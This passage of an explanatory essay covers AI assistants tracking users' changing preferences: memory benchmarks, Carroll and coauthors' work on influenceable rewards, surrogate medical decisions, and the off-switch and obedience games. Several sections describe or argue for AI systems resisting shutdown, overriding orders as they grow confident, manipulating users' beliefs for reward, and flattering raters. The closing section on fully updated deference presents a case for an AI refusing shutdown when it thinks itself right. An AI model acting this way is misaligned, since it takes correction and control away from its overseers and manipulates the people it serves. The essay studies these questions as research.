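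Chao and colleagues found that LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even when it had retrieved that evidence, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those with a false premise. When new evidence first arrived, the software found the corresponding old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both the old and new facts then stayed in memory, and for these questions the old one usually ranked first because it was closer to the wording of the question.

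Some scenarios require a riskier inference. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, which the test counts as evidence of a move. The user could be on holiday, so a good assistant might ask before changing the record. *CAPTURE* acknowledges that its labels don't record whether the assistant should have asked before updating.

Agents that have to act on a preference also struggle. For *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The agents completed a series of tasks for each user, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. Between some tasks, the user gained, lost or changed a preference. The agents had to infer these changes from conversations and from records of searches, orders and reviews, many of which were irrelevant.

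The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50% of tasks when it could see the full history. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 66% of tasks, but all four times on only 34%. When it had to rely on a memory it maintained itself, its average fell to 45%. Several weaker models did better with a memory than with the full history, probably because a short summary was easier for them to use.

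Scores generally fell over the first ten tasks in a series. Changing preferences may have contributed, but histories also grew longer, and mistakes in memory carried over from one task to the next. Even with the user's true preferences, Claude models averaged only about 51% and DeepSeek models about 53%. Agents did especially badly when they had to notice that something was missing and ask about it or look it up. Claude models averaged 27% on those tasks, compared with 46% on the other personalised tasks.

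Newer models appear to do better, though the tests aren't directly comparable. In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5 with a written memory had the highest score on tracking changes in preference, 79.9%, but it still used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. When given the full history instead of a written memory, it scored 73.1%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best assistants may now do better than these figures suggest.

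Larger models aren't necessarily better at disregarding old evidence. In the test by Chao and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about twice as high as the 9-billion-parameter one. But *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) examines how reliance on stale memories varies with model size and reports an effect that reverses direction between smaller and larger models. It also cites earlier work in which conflicting evidence could sway larger models more easily than smaller ones.

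### Remembering a preference and acting on it

An assistant can make a bad booking even when its record is up to date, because it may have the right preference on file and fail to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested for this in *Know It, Act on It* by examining the same preference in two ways. One question asked the assistant to recall the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other described a situation where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

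They ran both tests on 1,000 preferences from 50 invented people, using 16 systems. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini with the full history acted on 16.3%. Adding a memory product called Mem0 raised this to 54.6%, which suggests that short, explicit notes are easier to apply than long conversations. Across systems, assistants were least likely to act on preferences related to health, such as Ana's bad back, followed by those related to therapy and emotions. Failures involving health could also do the most harm.

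Recall also depended heavily on how the person expressed a preference. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of preferences that users stated outright, but only 56.1% of those they mentioned in passing while asking for help with something else. For Mem0, the figures were 97.7% and 30.9%. This makes a stored model more likely to go out of date, because people rarely announce that a preference has changed. Ana is more likely to mention her back while asking for help with an email to her manager than to ask the assistant to revise her travel profile.

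The team then looked at 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They gave the model the original conversation and, if that didn't help, stated the preference directly. In 31% of cases, the conversation was enough, so the software had failed to retrieve it. In 53%, the model couldn't extract the preference from the conversation and needed the direct statement. In the remaining 16%, the model didn't follow the preference even after the direct statement.

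None of the preferences in these tests had changed, so a fresher record wouldn't have prevented the failures.

### Preferences that spread too far

The opposite error is to apply a preference where it doesn't belong. Suppose Ana uses the same assistant at work and asks it to set up backups for her company's customer records. It has a note that she always buys the cheapest ticket, so it chooses the cheapest storage and the fewest backup copies. The note is still true of her holidays, but she never meant it to apply to customer records.

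In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built MemDrift, a set of 105 cases that pair memories from a user's private life with a professional task in a field such as healthcare, finance or law. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The merging tool has a setting for how thoroughly to check the data, and the memory makes the model more likely to choose "quick" over "comprehensive".

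The researchers ran each task without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then measured the share of important settings that became worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories of the trait.

Some of this effect came from shared vocabulary, as when a memory and a setting both contained the word "quick". To test this, the researchers swapped in memories of the same trait written for other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. Inside an open model, memories of a trait had much the same effect as a direct instruction to be hasty or cheap. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

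Memory software can make the problem worse by storing a preference without its context. A remark about buying cheap airline tickets might become "user is cost-conscious", which leaves out that the remark was about holidays. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its rate of 0.07 with neutral memories.

The team describes this result as a worst-case test. They revised each case up to four times to produce the largest effect they could, so the figures don't measure how often the error happens in ordinary use. They also scanned 6,062 real tools that agents can use and found settings that looked vulnerable in about 10% of them. They tried the same methods on 50 of the flagged tools and changed the settings in 42. In one example, the model made a software project public even though it contained code covered by medical privacy law.

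Memory software can also lose track of which details were fictional. If an adult once played a student in a role-playing game, an assistant could later put the student's details on the adult's CV. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants keep fictional details separate from real ones. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in only 26% of cases, and all seven memory systems built on it did worse.

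### Invented users and real ones

Most of these tests use invented users, which makes scoring easier because the researchers write the users' preferences and know what changed and when. With a real person, they might not be able to tell a changed preference from a careless answer, as the kidney study shows.

Invented users also talk differently from real ones. Xiao and colleagues compared conversations written by language models with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with chatbots. The generated conversations were more similar to one another, and their users stated preferences more openly. Assistants are much worse at remembering preferences mentioned in passing, so tests with invented users may make them look better than they are. On the other hand, real users can complain when an assistant forgets something, which most of these tests don't allow.

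AlpsBench uses 2,500 real conversation histories, but GPT-5.2 wrote the later dialogues in which users' details changed. GPT-5.2 also got the highest score for updating the record, 0.78 out of 1, though it may have had an advantage on text it had written itself. The score is closer to the practical limit than it looks, because two human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.84 on the same scale.

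Test designers also make their users change far more often than real people seem to. In *EvoArena* (2026), a set of tests for agents in changing conditions, about 85% of eligible personal preferences have one to five planned changes. In the real engagement data behind *PersonaMem-v3*, users kept returning to the same category in 77% of the trajectories.

The difference matters because an assistant can also report changes that didn't happen. Suppose it notices 90% of real changes and wrongly reports a change in 10% of stable preferences. If 85% of preferences have changed, 98% of its reports will be correct. If only 23% have, the figure drops to 73%, and it will often ask Ana about preferences that haven't changed, or overwrite them. In a test where nearly everyone's preferences change, these false reports would barely lower the assistant's score.

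The obvious remedy is to follow real people over time. *CAPTURE* recruited 40 participants for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. They all talked to the same assistant, which kept no memory of them, so that no personalised system could influence the histories later used for testing. But if 3% of preferences change each month, only about 2% would change in three weeks. To observe more than a few ordinary changes, researchers would have to follow many more people or continue for much longer.

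## Whether the present or the earlier self should decide

Even an assistant that knew exactly when a person's wishes changed would have to choose which of them to act on, and the current wish is not always the obvious choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four coauthors, begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant must either break a promise she asked it to keep or overrule what she wants now.

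In a second version of the story, the assistant caused the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She now eats badly and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

### A reward that changes

Planning problems in AI usually take the form of a *Markov decision process*, in which a system acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and his coauthors let the reward function change too. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they would judge a step, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both θ and the state of the world, s:

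> P( s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t )

The function R_θ gives the score that someone in cognitive state θ would assign to each step. The best plan may depend on θ, and the problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best under every θ that the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob a conspiracy theory, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state.

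| What the AI does in a round | Score by Bob's original judgment | Score by Bob's judgment as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows a conspiracy theory | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI scores each round by Bob's judgment at the time. Over three rounds, doing nothing scores a total of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores -100 in the first round and 100 in each of the next two, for a total of 100. So an AI that maximizes the total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

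With only two rounds, the AI would leave Bob alone, since influencing him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. The paper proves a more general result for problems with two possible reward functions, where the person can't return from the second to the first. An AI that scores this way and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the highest long-run average reward possible after it exceeds the highest possible without it. But planning only one step ahead also causes problems, because such a system will choose clickbait, which pleases people today and reduces their trust later.

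The numbers for Bob also describe a very different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but after exercising, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. The two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the scores and how they change can do both. One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. According to the paper, its argument does partly depend on such gaps, but in practice it will probably be very hard to get people to express everything relevant as a score.

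### Eight answers and their failures

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment they use.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
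| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop any further |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the development of their preferences unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
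| Privileged | One chosen version of the person, such as a better-informed one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of themselves they could become | Often allows only inaction |

Deferring to Bob's initial self protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him theories and try to restore his belief if he ever loses it, a problem called *lock-in*. Learning his preferences again every month may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more theories. Demski's rule of helping the current human, which scores the whole future by the person's present wishes, has the same problem if Bob already believes.

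Serving the earlier self can also change a person into someone who hates the result. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition urges him to write. He becomes a poet and dislikes the life, but the AI keeps urging him to write because his earlier self would have approved.

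A robot may interfere with what a person comes to enjoy, whether it serves their current preferences or their initial ones. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy whatever they do most. Each dish needs three onions, so a player who enjoys delivering onions can enjoy more of their deliveries. A robot that maximises real-time reward may block the plates until the player starts delivering onions. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes may keep them away from onions in case they start to like delivering them.

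Letting a person's final self decide gives a system the most freedom to manipulate them, though it has some appeal because people often understand a choice better in retrospect. An AI with this objective will convert Bob even in a single round, because once converted, he will rate the conversion at 100.

ParetoUD, the paper's attempt to satisfy every version of a person at once, allows a plan only if each version would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Among those plans, it picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This lets Bob's original self block the conspiracy theories, but it also lets Diana's tired self block the nudges. Carroll and his coauthors suggest that if the rule allows no useful action, developers should ask whether to build the system.

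These objectives matter in practice because some of them resemble common training methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use the person's judgment at each moment. When people compare finished answers to train a chatbot, they judge in retrospect, so training can reward the chatbot for flattering them or hiding information. A developer could also fit a reward model to one person and then train a chatbot on long simulated conversations with that person. If a therapy chatbot learned its user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. The resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions, and small examples like Bob's prove only that these failures are possible. But clickbait and flattering chatbots already exist, as the analysis would predict.

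### Promises to oneself

This problem is older than AI assistants. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to hold them to a present decision against a later wish. In psychiatry, someone with bipolar disorder might authorise treatment that they expect to refuse during a manic episode. Unlike Bob, people in these arrangements say in advance which later wishes to ignore, and they can judge whether the arrangement served them once the episode has passed.

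Dementia usually removes the second feature. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems remarkably happy. He imagines that before she became ill, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she now caught pneumonia, antibiotics would cure it.

Dworkin thinks the document should bind Margo's doctors. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and comfort, from *critical interests*, which rest on a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole go well. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to those convictions. Margo can still enjoy her days, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view stands.

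The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the earlier Margo too much power. Many people live day to day and have no settled plan for how their lives should end. Those who sign a directive may know little about what dementia would be like for them, and the directive takes away their chance to change their minds. Dresser also suggests that severe dementia may change someone so much that the signer has no special authority over the patient. She thinks the doctors should protect the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life.

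Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether a person must be able to reflect on their life for their present interests to prevail. Dworkin favours Margo's earlier self because she can no longer reconsider her wishes. Ana still can, so his argument doesn't justify an assistant overruling her. An assistant that holds Ana to an earlier wish needs a different justification, such as her own request to be bound.

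### Deciding for people who can't answer

A patient in a coma has no current wish to follow, so a relative or another *surrogate* usually decides. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if able and the moral claim that following that decision is right. A perfect prediction would answer only the factual question.

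Surrogates often mispredict what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. When patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall. But a 1994 study of 50 pairs, summarised in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, linked earlier discussions to a 29% increase in accuracy.

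These percentages can also make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them could have done slightly better by always guessing the drug. After allowing for chance, as in the stability score for the kidney study, agreement on this question was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

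Some of these errors have little to do with poor memory. Older adults interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely set aside their own. Differences in how willing partners were to take risks may also explain some wrong predictions.

A written record avoids the surrogate's guesswork but may be out of date. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes about treatment, place of death or the aims of their care. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their wishes was 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked. Earlier reviews found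 that wishes were stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

Asking more often also makes it more likely that a careless answer will look like a change. In the earlier example of a person with a settled view and a 10% rate of careless answers, asking five times instead of twice raises the chance of at least one difference from 18% to 41%. Careless answers could therefore produce a rise of about this size. But several of the studies found that changes were linked to patients' health, their emotions and how well they understood their prognosis, which careless answers wouldn't easily explain. Broad aims may also last longer than these figures suggest. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which followed frail older people for 24 weeks, the importance of extending life was stable for only 61% of participants, but that of five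 other aims, such as comfort and independence, was stable for at least 80%.

Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes instead of relying on recorded wishes. This is good advice when patients can still take part, but when a patient can't, somebody has to use the record or guess.

### A model of the patient

A computer might predict a patient's wishes better than a relative can. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these cases were easier than the rest.

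*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that in 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical *patient preference predictor*, which would use surveys of people similar to the patient. Critics objected that a prediction based on someone's age or religion doesn't respect their own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded with the P4, a language model trained further on material about the individual, such as emails, health records and interviews. The P4 is meant to predict what the patient wanted when they were last able to decide, so its stored model of the patient is meant to stop at that date.

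Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted that such a model could apply a patient's personal reasoning, and thought it might default to the most common views in its original training data. Other critics pointed out that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the design and proposes a different AI tool.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer that many of these problems call for experiments, and that surrogates are fallible too. A family can respect that a grandfather would refuse treatment without understanding why. Starke and Jox have since helped to build a related prototype with somewhat different methods, which was right up to 70.6% of the time. That is close to the usual figure for surrogates, but the simple rule's 78.5% shows how much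 such scores depend on the questions asked.

Predictions of what a patient would want are hard to test. A patient in a coma can't confirm a prediction, and if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can check it afterwards. A patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Researchers therefore test predictors by asking people who can still answer about imagined situations. But if serious illness changes what people want, a predictor could match a healthy person's answers and still be wrong about what they would want as a patient.

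Making predictors more accurate also wouldn't settle who should decide. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they based decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many interviewees thought surrogates should determine how to make the decision.

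### Preferences made by asking

The discussion so far has assumed that each self has its own wishes and that the difficulty is choosing between them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including interaction with the system that asks about them. People view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor gives the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People often value something more after choosing it.

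Ana's assistant could ask whether she would pay $150 to avoid changing planes, or whether she would change planes to save $150. She might say no to both, and neither answer would be a mistake. The question helps to shape the answer, so a more recent answer isn't automatically a better guide. The stored model likewise reflects the questions and options she saw earlier.

Some wishes are easier to shape than others. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing changes preferences most when they are already weak or uncertain. The wording of a question may affect whether Ana takes an aisle seat, but it is unlikely to make her forget her back pain.

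Since influence is unavoidable, Kanwal and Tran propose to limit it. They compare the preferences that they expect a person to have after using a system with those expected under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ_t is the distance between them at time t, the system must satisfy two limits:

> Δ_t ≤ δ at every t, and the sum of Δ_t over all t ≤ B

The first limit caps how far the person's preferences can shift from the baseline at any one time, and the second caps the total shift. A separate condition requires the person to endorse the result when they look back. By itself, this condition would have the same weakness as the final objective, because the system could shape the self who looks back. The limits on influence reduce that risk, but somebody still has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison for an educational system,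 and they accept that "no intervention" is a poor standard when addiction or discrimination has shaped what someone wants. Their proposal is a sketch and doesn't settle how to measure distance from the baseline.

### What a stored model may do

When Ana's assistant can't reach her, it may act on its stored model of her, but only until she can answer. She could also give the model more authority in advance. Ballantyne and Style, commenting on the P4, suggested that it could draft an advance directive for a person to edit and approve while they still can. Their approval would turn the prediction into their own decision.

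A stored model may also hold someone to a commitment, if they created the model for that purpose. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, proposes a written charter for AI agents, setting out their purpose, their limits and who may override them. The charter's authority comes from the conditions in which the person wrote it, including careful thought and some distance from temptation. In his example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any contract renewal above a 5% threshold before accepting it, then at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and asks the finance chief to decide, rather than obeying or refusing the order.

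Ana chose cheap flights for two years because they suited her, but she never asked anyone to hold her to that choice, so her request for a direct flight should prevail. It would be different if she had told the assistant, "Until my physiotherapist clears me, don't book a tight connection, even if I see a bargain and insist." The assistant could then delay a midnight booking and remind her of what she had said. It would be acting on an old wish, but she would have chosen which later wish it should resist and when the arrangement should end.

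Alice also told her assistant which requests to refuse, so it has a reason to hesitate when she first asks for fast food. But she didn't set an end date or say how she could withdraw the instruction. If she still wants to cancel it a week later, when she isn't hungry and understands the risk to her health, the assistant should let her, as long as it hasn't been trying to change her mind.

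## Why a system that learns enough may stop deferring

Alice's assistant should let her cancel her old instruction, but it also needs a reason to do so. Harms proposes making deference the system's goal. Another approach is to leave the system unsure what its principal wants, so that letting the principal decide gives better results by the principal's own standards. Such a system defers because the principal knows something it doesn't, so it gains less by deferring as it learns more about them.

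### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this incentive in a game between a human and a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an action worth u to the human. The human knows u. The robot wants u to be high but has only beliefs about it. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. This is worth E(u), the average of u over the robot's beliefs.
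- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

If an action's value to the human is u, a human who never errs allows it only when u is above 0, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E(max(u, 0)). This is at least as much as acting immediately, which is worth E(u), or doing nothing, which is worth 0, because the human blocks the action when it would be harmful. If the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly the best option.

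Suppose Ana's assistant has found a cheap, non-refundable flight with a change of planes. It thinks there is a 60% chance that her back has recovered enough for the flight, in which case taking it is worth +10. Otherwise, taking it is worth −20. Booking it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and dropping the idea is worth 0. Letting Ana decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will refuse if the flight would hurt her.

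A month later, the assistant has seen her carry luggage and book a tennis court, and it is 99% sure that the flight would suit her. Booking is now worth 9.7 and letting her decide is worth 9.9, so it gains only 0.2 by asking. If Ana makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting her decide is worth:

> 0.99 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.01 × 20 × e = 9.9 − 10.1e

This falls below 9.7 when e is more than about 2%. An assistant that thinks she errs more often than that will book without asking. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

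| Chance that the flight suits Ana | Value of booking at once | Value of letting an error-free Ana decide | Highest error rate at which the assistant still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Real people would often fail to meet the stricter of these standards, judging by how often participants in the kidney study contradicted themselves. People may be more reliable about their own flights, but probably not 99.8% reliable.

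The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on u. If lightning were to switch it off at random, it would have no reason to leave the switch exposed. For a robot whose beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors give the gain from waiting, compared with the better alternative, as:

> Δ = σ² · E(π′) − |μ| · P(C)

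Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, so E(π′) is high for a discerning human. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. If the human still sometimes overrules the robot by mistake, the second term remains, and Δ becomes negative.

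*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the original paper's normal distribution and error pattern typically unrealistic.

A well-designed robot may sometimes override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't keep a robot deferential just by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that could never become confident about Ana would be safe to correct but wouldn't help her much.

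### How obedience falls as a system learns

A system's willingness to obey can change over a long relationship, which a single proposed action doesn't show. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game in which a human gives a robot an order in every round. The robot can follow the order or take the action it estimates the human would like most. The human's preferences are weights on the features of each action, like the eight weights in the kidney models. The human usually gives the best order but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when little is at stake.

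Milli and her coauthors proved that the best robot treats a person's orders as evidence of how much the person values each feature of an outcome, then acts on its average estimate of those values. On average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and it obeys every order only if the person never errs. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes were harder to learn from, but the robot eventually gained more by disobeying them.

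All this assumes the robot knows which features matter. When the simulated robot was missing some of them, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more than necessary, but it still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

Suppose Ana's assistant represents flights only by price, and she asks it to book a direct flight for $390. The alternatives are $240 with a change of planes and $900 in business class. If she likes low prices, the $240 flight is best, and if she likes high prices, the $900 flight is. No weight on price makes $390 the single best choice, so the assistant can only treat her request as a mistake and will never book that flight, however often she asks.

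Milli and colleagues propose a test that would catch this error. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. Then, for each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so one that often fails is probably missing some and should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test made robots with missing features more useful and did not make the others less useful in the long run.

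### What each side knows

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to the decision. In practice that knowledge may be split, as when Ana knows how her back feels and the assistant knows the fare rules. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extended the game to cases like this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the system may act without letting the human decide, even if the human never errs.

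In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. Only the person can see which version the computer runs, and only the assistant can see which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
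|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, because on 1.0 the crash outweighs the benefit. The average result is +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that code can at worst fail harmlessly, and asks only about the newer code. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is the newer code, so they are right both to refuse it on 1.0 and to allow it on 2.0.

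Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant never needs to defer if it observes everything the person observes, and can always defer if the person observes everything it observes. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can make the assistant defer less often. These results are for a single decision and assume that asking has no downside.

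Ana's assistant will therefore keep deferring to her only while she knows something relevant that it doesn't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what the assistant can learn by watching her. If her choice is best under two different goals, the assistant can't be certain from seeing it which goal she has, even if she never makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want to save money or to arrive early. She picks a flight that is the only best choice for saving money, but one of two equally good choices for arriving early. If she breaks ties at random, she is twice as likely to pick this flight if she wants to save money, so the assistant becomes two-thirds sure that she does. If exactly the same flights were best under both goals, the assistant couldn't tell the goals apart from any number of such bookings and would have to ask. The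 paper's solution is for the person to choose partly to inform the assistant, and for the assistant to interpret the choice that way.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors noted an important limitation of their game: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, develops this into a general objection that Yudkowsky has defended.

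The entry imagines an AI that is unsure which of three objectives is correct and believes that people know. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that it picked the wrong one. The other two are now equally likely. Suppose that fully achieving the correct objective scores 1 and pursuing a wrong one scores 0. With some invented numbers for what people and the AI could achieve, its options are:

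| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guesses between the remaining objectives and acts now | 0.5 |
| Lets people shut it down and pursue the correct objective themselves | 0.7 |
| Avoids shutdown, observes people until it is nearly sure, then acts | 0.95 |

People score less than 1 because they are less capable than the AI. The AI would still rather be shut down than guess, but its best option is to observe people first, because it can then combine their knowledge of the objective with its own greater ability.

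An AI may stop deferring before it has learned enough to act alone. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before then. So a developer can't count on a long initial period of deference.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn the objective by observation probably wouldn't prevent this. The AI was willing to be shut down only because it expected people to pursue the correct objective well, and if they do, it can learn the objective from their behaviour. If their behaviour serves every remaining objective equally well, the AI could probably do something similar and do it better. And if nothing could ever reveal the answer, the AI would act on an average of the possibilities, just as if it had a fixed objective. A participant in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agreed that uncertainty matters only while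 there is still something to learn, but didn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection.

The AI's refusal to shut down would serve people well if it had learned the correct objective, but its way of learning may lead to a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to consult people while it is unsure about the colour. Once it knows the colour, it has no further reason to consult them, because it has no doubt about the paperclips.

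### Whether a model can be beyond correction

Stuart Russell, who coauthored the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, thought the objection misunderstood the proposal, and he explained why in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that the paperclip AI goes wrong because its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, assigns zero probability to anything people really want. A sensible design would start with a broad prior that includes the truth and act cautiously while it learned. Even if the prior left out the exact truth, it might include an objective that gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, which would probably be far better than they could do alone.

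Russell also pointed out that avoiding shutdown to keep observing is itself an action, so the AI should propose it and let people refuse, unless it is certain what they would decide. If continuing to observe is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem. If the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should ask, because it can't be sure that people would agree.

Suppose the true objective is among those the AI considers, and the AI refuses to shut down because it expects to serve that objective better than people would. Defenders of this approach can argue that shutting it down would be a mistake if the AI is right. If it is wrong, the problem is a false belief, and more capable systems should have fewer of those. On this view, the argument about fully updated deference is about bad priors.

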